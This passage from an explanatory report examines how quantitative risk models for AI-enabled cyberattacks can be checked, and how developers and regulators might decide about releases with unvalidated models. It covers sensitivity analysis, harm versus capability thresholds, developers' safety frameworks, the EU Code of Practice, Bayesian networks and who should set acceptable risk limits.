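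Rebuilding a model also requires the first team to explain its work. Lewis and colleagues found that reviewers couldn't follow individual calculations through the Reactor Safety Study, and that this had severely hampered much of the peer review. If a developer publishes only its final estimate, outsiders can't rebuild the model to check it.

#### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. It takes little effort and helps an analyst decide what to measure next. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, the best guesses are 10 gangs and 200 attempts per gang, or 2,000 attempts a year. If the number of gangs varies across its plausible range of 1 to 40, the total ranges from 200 to 8,000, a 40-fold spread. If the attempts per gang vary from 75 to 500, the total ranges only from 750 to 5,000, about a sevenfold spread. Counting gangs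 more accurately would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than learning how often each one attacks.

If a model's result barely changes across an input's whole plausible range, an error in that input may not matter much. But Jackson and colleagues warn that the conclusions of AI risk models could often change completely between equally reasonable assumptions. Finding this would still be useful, because a regulator would learn that a precise total has little support.

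An analyst can vary only the inputs her model includes. The Reactor Safety Study could have varied every number in its treatment of small leaks without revealing anything about a tsunami. Varying an input over a narrow range can also make a result look stable. If SaferAI's researchers had considered only 8 to 12 gangs, the same analysis would have suggested that attempts per gang mattered more.

#### Stability of rankings

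Many decisions need only a ranking of the options. One risk model might estimate the losses from an attack at $5 million a year and another at $50 million, but if both rank staff training first, better backups second and a new firewall third, a hospital knows what to buy first. Jackson and colleagues think agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than getting the total right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar view in 1979, when it let its staff use the study to compare designs.

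Analysts can rank the factors in a risk model by their Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds to the result over every possible order of adding the factors. They can then test the ranking by repeating the calculation with different experts' estimates. If the number of attackers comes out as the most important factor whichever expert supplies the estimates, the ranking at least doesn't depend on one person's opinion.

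SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI model, which fails a basic test of order. Passing such tests wouldn't prove that a ranking is right, because every version of the risk model could make the same mistake. In the earlier example of two routes into a hospital, all the analysts who treated the attacker's choice as a coin toss would have ranked closing the email route first, however much their other estimates differed, and all would have been wrong if the attacker switched routes.

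#### Several risk models side by side

Comparing risk models with different structures can sometimes reveal a faulty structure, which varying the numbers within one model can't do. Workshop participants largely agreed that AI will need several risk models. For example, one model might follow individual attacks step by step, while another maps the causes of cybercrime as a network. If they give similar results, the choice of structure probably matters less. If they disagree, the difference shows which assumptions deserve attention.

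Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging combines several forecasts and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. These weights depend on a record of past predictions, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes. Analysts could give every risk model equal weight, but then a group could change the average by publishing three versions of its own model. More fundamentally, Thompson and Smith see no clear reason why a collection of imperfect simulations should represent the probability of anything, since it contains whatever researchers happened to build.

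Reporting each risk model's result separately seems better than averaging them. Suppose three models predict yearly losses of $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, and a fourth predicts $60 million because it allows for successful gangs hiring more people. The average of $22.5 million matches none of the predictions and hides the question of whether gangs will grow, which researchers could investigate.

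Jackson and colleagues compare two existing methods for modeling the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, SaferAI's scenarios and a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds. They discuss the assumptions and strengths of each, but don't run both on the same attack. Doing so would be a useful test, but the methods share a weakness. SaferAI's risk models leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and a standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback loops without an extension. If both methods gave similar results for an attack that depends heavily on feedback, that would be weak evidence that either was right.

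#### When a pass expires

A risk model that passes any of these checks can go out of date when the world changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it, so that analysts can see which assumptions a new event undermines. Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to revise a risk model, but they generally preferred revising it after a substantive change, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, to relying on fixed dates alone. For a cyber risk model checked against losses in 2022, the arrival of agents that can carry out most of an attack would be such a change, although the check would still be good evidence about criminals in 2022.

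## Deciding with a risk model that has not been validated

Developers and regulators have to decide about a release long before anyone can compare its risk model with the worst outcomes. How much this matters depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that the same risk model may be good enough for one purpose but not another, so whoever builds one should first state what it is for.

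### What each use requires

| Use | What the risk model has to get right | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps | The steps and the assumptions | A written scenario that specialists have criticised |
| Ranking safeguards | Which safeguard prevents more harm | A ranking that survives plausible changes to inputs and scenarios |
| Comparing AI systems | The difference between them | The same tests under the same conditions, and evidence about who would use each system |
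| Setting a threshold | The link between a measurable sign and the harm | Cautious estimates, and a limit from someone entitled to set it |
| Declaring a release acceptable | The total risk, including what the scenarios leave out | An upper estimate, tests of the main links, a matching deployment and outside review |

Finding gaps in testing doesn't require numbers. An analyst who writes out a ransomware attack step by step may notice that nobody has tested whether AI helps with negotiating the ransom. Comparing two AI systems does require numbers, but some errors in them cancel out. If attackers succeed 6% of the time with one system and 9% with another, the second is 1.5 times as dangerous whether there are 100 attackers or 1,000. But an error in the number of attackers doesn't cancel out if the second system is open-weight and attracts more of them.

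Most risk models cover only some of the ways an AI system could cause harm, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of the resulting totals are effectively lower bounds. Suppose a model estimates $14.3 million of yearly damage from one kind of attack but leaves out three others that would each cause another $3 million. The real total is $23.3 million, so a regulator who relied on the estimate would wrongly approve the release under a $20 million limit. If the estimate for the first attack were $25 million, the regulator could reject the release without knowing about the others. A partial estimate can therefore show that a release exceeds a limit, provided it isn't too high for the attacks it covers, but it can't show that a release stays within one.

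Jackson and colleagues think lower bounds may be adequate for choosing between safeguards. They often are, but omitting scenarios can also change how the safeguards rank. Suppose one safeguard cuts the $14.3 million by 30% and another cuts it by 20%. The first looks better because it prevents $4.3 million of damage and the other prevents $2.9 million. But if the second would also prevent 60% of $8 million in fraud losses that the model leaves out, it prevents $7.7 million in total and is the better choice. An analyst can partly guard against this by asking which safeguards would also work against attacks she hasn't modelled.

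### A $20 million limit

Suppose a regulator allows at most $20 million of damage a year. A developer uses the small example from the cyberattack risk models, in which AI raises four factors and increases damage from $5 million to a central estimate of $14.3 million and an upper estimate of $42 million. Only the central estimate is under the limit, so the release is acceptable only if the regulator uses that figure.

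| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate must be under $20 million | $14.3 million | Release |
| The chance of exceeding $20 million must be under 10%, if the four factors vary independently | About 5% | Release |
| The same, if experts give the simulated range only a two-thirds chance of being right | About 17% | Don't release |
| The same, if the four factors rise and fall together | About 25% | Don't release |
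| The upper estimate must be under $20 million | $42 million | Don't release |

Every row uses the same estimates of how much AI raises each factor. The three middle rows also apply the same 10% limit and differ only in what the analyst assumes about correlation and the risk model's reliability. A developer that could choose its rule after seeing the numbers could reach either decision and defend it with correct arithmetic. The regulator should therefore fix the rule and the treatment of correlations in advance. It should also state whether the limit applies to total damage or to uplift, which in this example is only $9.3 million by the central estimate.

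The right rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. A developer that runs an AI system on its own servers can withdraw it if the damage turns out worse than expected, so the central estimate may be a reasonable basis for a limited release. Nobody can recall published weights, so the upper estimate deserves much more attention in a decision to publish them.

The central-estimate rule gives a developer no reason to reduce its uncertainty, because the width of its range doesn't affect the decision. The upper-estimate rule gives it a reason to do more research, but also a reason to choose experts who tend to give narrow ranges, so an outside reviewer should check how the developer arrived at the upper figure.

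### Capability thresholds and harm thresholds

Developers rarely set limits in dollars or deaths. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks and found that most describe what an AI model can do. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, covers an AI model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Magic, a smaller developer, instead included a condition based on attackers' costs, which is met if the AI model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover such flaws or break critical infrastructure.

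Harm thresholds start from the damage. xAI's framework refers to events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Meta's framework starts with outcomes such as widespread losses from automated fraud, then works back to the attacks that could produce them and the abilities those attacks require.

A developer can test for a capability before release but can't measure harm until afterwards, so a harm threshold always needs a risk model. The two can work together if the developer derives the capability threshold from the harm limit. In the $20 million example, 100 actors each make 4 attempts a year and a success does $250,000 of damage. If nothing else changes, damage reaches the limit when the chance of success reaches 20%:

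100 × 4 × 0.20 × $250,000 = $20 million a year

The developer could then look for the test score that corresponds to a 20% chance. If AI also doubles the number of actors, a 10% chance reaches the limit, so the developer needs a stricter test. A capability threshold therefore depends on deployment assumptions, even when a framework doesn't state them.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which leave the developer to decide what counts as meaningful. They note that an early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating an AI model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed this figure for unknown reasons.

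The wording of a decision can also determine who bears the burden of proof. If a developer says that it can't rule out a dangerous ability, uncertainty counts as a reason for more safeguards. OpenAI instead asked readers to accept a negative finding when it stated that its GPT-5.6 models did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the earlier example of a failed capability test, a 7% chance remained that the AI model was dangerous. A developer could truthfully say both that it had found no dangerous ability and that it could not rule one out, so a regulator needs the 7% figure, or at least a range.

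### What developers' frameworks commit them to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

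On risk modelling, Meta scored highest with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta earned its score by committing to map the causes of each catastrophic outcome and publishing example scenarios. xAI listed five steps by which someone could use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios.

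No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can check whether its capability thresholds are strict enough. Stelling and colleagues add that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both had clauses that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

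These scores measure written commitments, so a company with careful private practices would score badly if its public document were brief, and one that broke detailed promises could score well. The assessors work for SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models and helped write the framework of G42, one of the 12 companies. Their criteria reward the kind of risk management SaferAI recommends, though they published their reasoning for every score so that others could disagree.

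At least one of the frameworks has changed since the assessment closed. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026. The old version was one of four that received the highest score, 50%, for committing to stop if safeguards proved inadequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development in those circumstances. If a company can change what it has to do after crossing a threshold, outsiders can't hold it to that threshold for long.

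### The EU Code of Practice

Some of these commitments now have legal weight. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" methods of systemic risk modelling without defining them. They find no consensus among researchers about what those methods are.

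In the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with less advanced ones. This general exception makes sense for an AI model that is obviously too weak to be dangerous. For a stronger model, ruling out the risk is the hardest part of the work, and a simple method is unlikely to do it conclusively. The chapter also calls for evaluations throughout a model's life and continued checks that signatories' safeguards work.

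According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, and to using their risk modelling when they design evaluations. Modelling the risk first is sensible because the developer can then choose tests that measure a step in the scenario. The developer must also have independent evaluators test the AI model, unless it can't find a qualified evaluator or the AI model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code.

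The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which don't account for differences in users, safeguards and tools. The Code also relies on the state of the art, but if nobody has validated a risk model for catastrophic harm, a developer can use the best available method and still have little idea of the risk.

California instead requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage developers to write vague commitments, since a company is more likely to be caught breaking a specific one, such as "fewer than 1 attack in 100 gets past our safeguards", than a vague one, such as "we will take appropriate measures".

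### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues want to replace yes-or-no capability cut-offs with probabilities calculated with a Bayesian network. Its variables include the AI model's skill, the attackers' resources and the target's defences, with arrows between those that affect each other. The probabilities come from tests, incident records and expert estimates. The final variable is the threshold, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

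Suppose a regulator has decided to act if the probability of "intolerable" damage, meaning more than $20 million a year, exceeds 20%. Suppose also that experts think there is a 30% chance that an AI model can carry out an attack unaided and a 60% chance that most targets have strong defences.

| Can the AI model attack unaided? | Targets' defences | Chance of more than $20 million in damage |
|---|---|---|
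| Yes | Strong | 20% |
| Yes | Weak | 60% |
| No | Strong | 2% |
| No | Weak | 10% |

The overall probability is the average of the four rows, weighted by how likely each one is:

0.3 × (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60) + 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

The AI model then passes a difficult attack simulation. If 80% of AI models that can attack unaided would pass, and 10% of those that can't, the chance that this one can attack unaided rises from 30% to 77%. The probability of intolerable damage rises to 29%, so the regulator acts. If a survey then shows that most targets do have strong defences, that probability falls to 16% and the release is within the limit again, even though the AI model's abilities haven't changed.

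The network's result also depends heavily on guesses. If the expert who gave the 60% in the second row had said 30%, the probability after the passed test would be 19.8%, just under the regulator's limit, instead of 29%. Larger networks need many more guesses. A variable with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Data on AI-enabled attacks is often unavailable, and experts disagree about threats that nobody has seen yet. Security companies may exaggerate a threat to sell their products, which would bias any baseline taken from their reports. Simple networks often treat each step as a success or a failure and ignore everything in between. A network also goes out of date unless someone keeps revising both its arrows and its numbers.

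They suggest several checks on a network, such as comparing its structure with known attack patterns and seeing whether it would have predicted new incidents. They also argue that Bayesian networks work better with scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically requires established historical records. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, because SaferAI ran its simulations largely on expert estimates, and a network with few records would depend on expert judgement too.

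Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect network couldn't determine which risks are intolerable, which they regard as a question for society. The 20% in the example came from the regulator and couldn't have been calculated.

### Who sets the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations are deciding which risks are acceptable, a decision that belongs to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the same as the risks of everyday life.

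The framework scores support their complaint. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented how it chose the level of risk it would accept, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. As Jackson and colleagues note, Starr also observed that safety standards change slowly when the people exposed to a risk don't control it. For example, a hospital patient has no say in whether a developer releases an AI model that helps criminals lock the hospital's records.

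Khlaaf and Myers West also think the thresholds are too weak to count as safety engineering. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A function fails 1% to 10% of the time at the lowest grade and at most 0.01% of the time at the highest. The released safeguards in an earlier example stopped 80% of attempts, so their 20% failure rate is too high for even the lowest grade. The comparison is a little unfair because people look for weak points in a safeguard against misuse, and its failure rate changes as they learn. But no developer in the 2025 assessment had committed to any measurable failure rate for its safeguards against misuse.

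They therefore want quantitative limits for a specific use, approved by public bodies, and object to general capability tests that can't show whether a system meets such a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of an AI model counts against capability thresholds for a similar reason.

Another objection is that the probabilities lack support, and that stating them precisely makes guesses look more reliable than they are. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that detailed risk models can have this effect when data is poor. The nuclear industry had this problem when its regulator publicised a total risk estimate and later had to disown it.

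Proponents reply that decisions involve estimates even when nobody writes them down. A developer that releases an AI model has implicitly judged the risk acceptable, and critics can't correct an estimate that was never stated. Stelling and colleagues add that explicit limits make it easier to see when a company weakens its standards. Touzet and colleagues largely agree with the critics about who should decide, and they leave the choice of limits to policymakers. In one arrangement they propose, developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance.

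The proponents seem right that hidden estimates are worse than visible ones. But visible estimates may still not be good enough to justify approving a release, and the critics' warning applies most strongly to that decision. The two sides could agree to use numbers to find weak assumptions and choose safeguards, but not to treat a total risk estimate as proof of safety. Their remaining disagreement is about general-purpose products. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military systems and critical infrastructure, where a buyer can specify the use. A company that sells a chatbot to everyone has no single use to assess, so it would have to set limits for the riskiest uses it can identify and admit that its list of them is incomplete.

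### Other ways to decide

A precautionary regulator could refuse any release until the developer shows that it is safe. This avoids relying on a doubtful estimate of total risk, but people can imagine a disaster involving almost any new AI model, so the regulator has to say what evidence would satisfy it. Precaution is easier to apply to irreversible or catastrophic harms, where waiting usually does less harm than being wrong. Safety engineers also use a milder rule: reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. This mostly requires comparing safeguards, which suits an unvalidated risk model, but it doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

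A safety case could combine a risk model with other evidence, such as test results and records of how the developer designed the system. Feakins and colleagues warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already taken. Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which engineers gather from the start of development until they retire the system. A safety case would help, but it wouldn't remove the need for a limit, because someone must still decide what is "acceptably safe".

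Independent reviewers can check any of these methods. Jackson and colleagues report the view that an organisation that helps a developer with its risk model shouldn't later audit it, and they suggest research into assigning evaluators at random. Developers may also need legal protection before they will disclose a risk they haven't yet fixed. Participants suggested publishing the general findings and showing sensitive details only to trusted bodies. Reviewers can find mistakes and challenge assumptions, but they can't provide the missing data on events that haven't happened.

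Staged release limits the damage while the developer learns more. Suppose one attacker in ten gets access during a three-month trial of the AI system in the $20 million example. The extra damage would be about $230,000 by the central estimate and $920,000 by the upper one, both small compared with the yearly limit. However, the developer would learn little about which estimate is right by counting only successful attacks. It should expect about 0.6 extra successes under the central estimate and 2 under the upper one, and chance could easily hide that difference. Counting attempts would be much more informative, because the developer should expect 7 extra attempts under the central estimate and 19 under the upper one.

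That calculation assumes that attackers behave the same way during the trial as after it. Patient attackers may wait for wider access, and a developer that admits only vetted customers will see few attackers. Staged release also doesn't work for open weights, because anyone who has them can share them.

### A form for a risk claim

A developer could state its claim on one page using the following form. The hypothetical example uses the figures from the $20 million decision.

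| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Yearly damage from ransomware attacks on clinics will stay under $20 million after release |
| Decision it supports | Whether to give the public access to a hosted AI assistant |
| Hazard | The assistant with its coding tools and safeguards, in the hands of small criminal gangs |
| Scenarios left out | Invoice fraud, attacks on larger hospitals, and accidents involving the assistant's own agents |
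| Baseline | 100 gangs × 4 attempts × 5% success × $250,000 = $5 million a year |
| Estimate with AI | Central $14.3 million, upper $42 million |
| Source of the numbers | Police records for the baseline; expert estimates of a 0% to 70% increase in each factor |
| Deployment assumptions | All gangs can get access; clinics' defences stay as they are; no safeguard reduces the number of attempts |
| Correlation | One calculation with independent factors and one with factors that rise together |
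| Validation | One trial of AI's effect on breaking into networks; no check of the total against real losses |
| Limit, and who set it | $20 million a year in total damage, set by the regulator after public consultation |
| Decision rule, fixed in advance | Less than a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, even if the factors rise together |
| Result | About 25%, so the claim fails |
| Decision | No public release; a three-month trial with one-tenth of the planned access |
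| What would change the decision | Evidence that safeguards stop most attempts, or that the factors are mostly independent |
| Outside reviewer | An organisation that did not help build the risk model |
| Expires | After three months, or sooner if the AI model, its tools or the known methods of attack change substantially |
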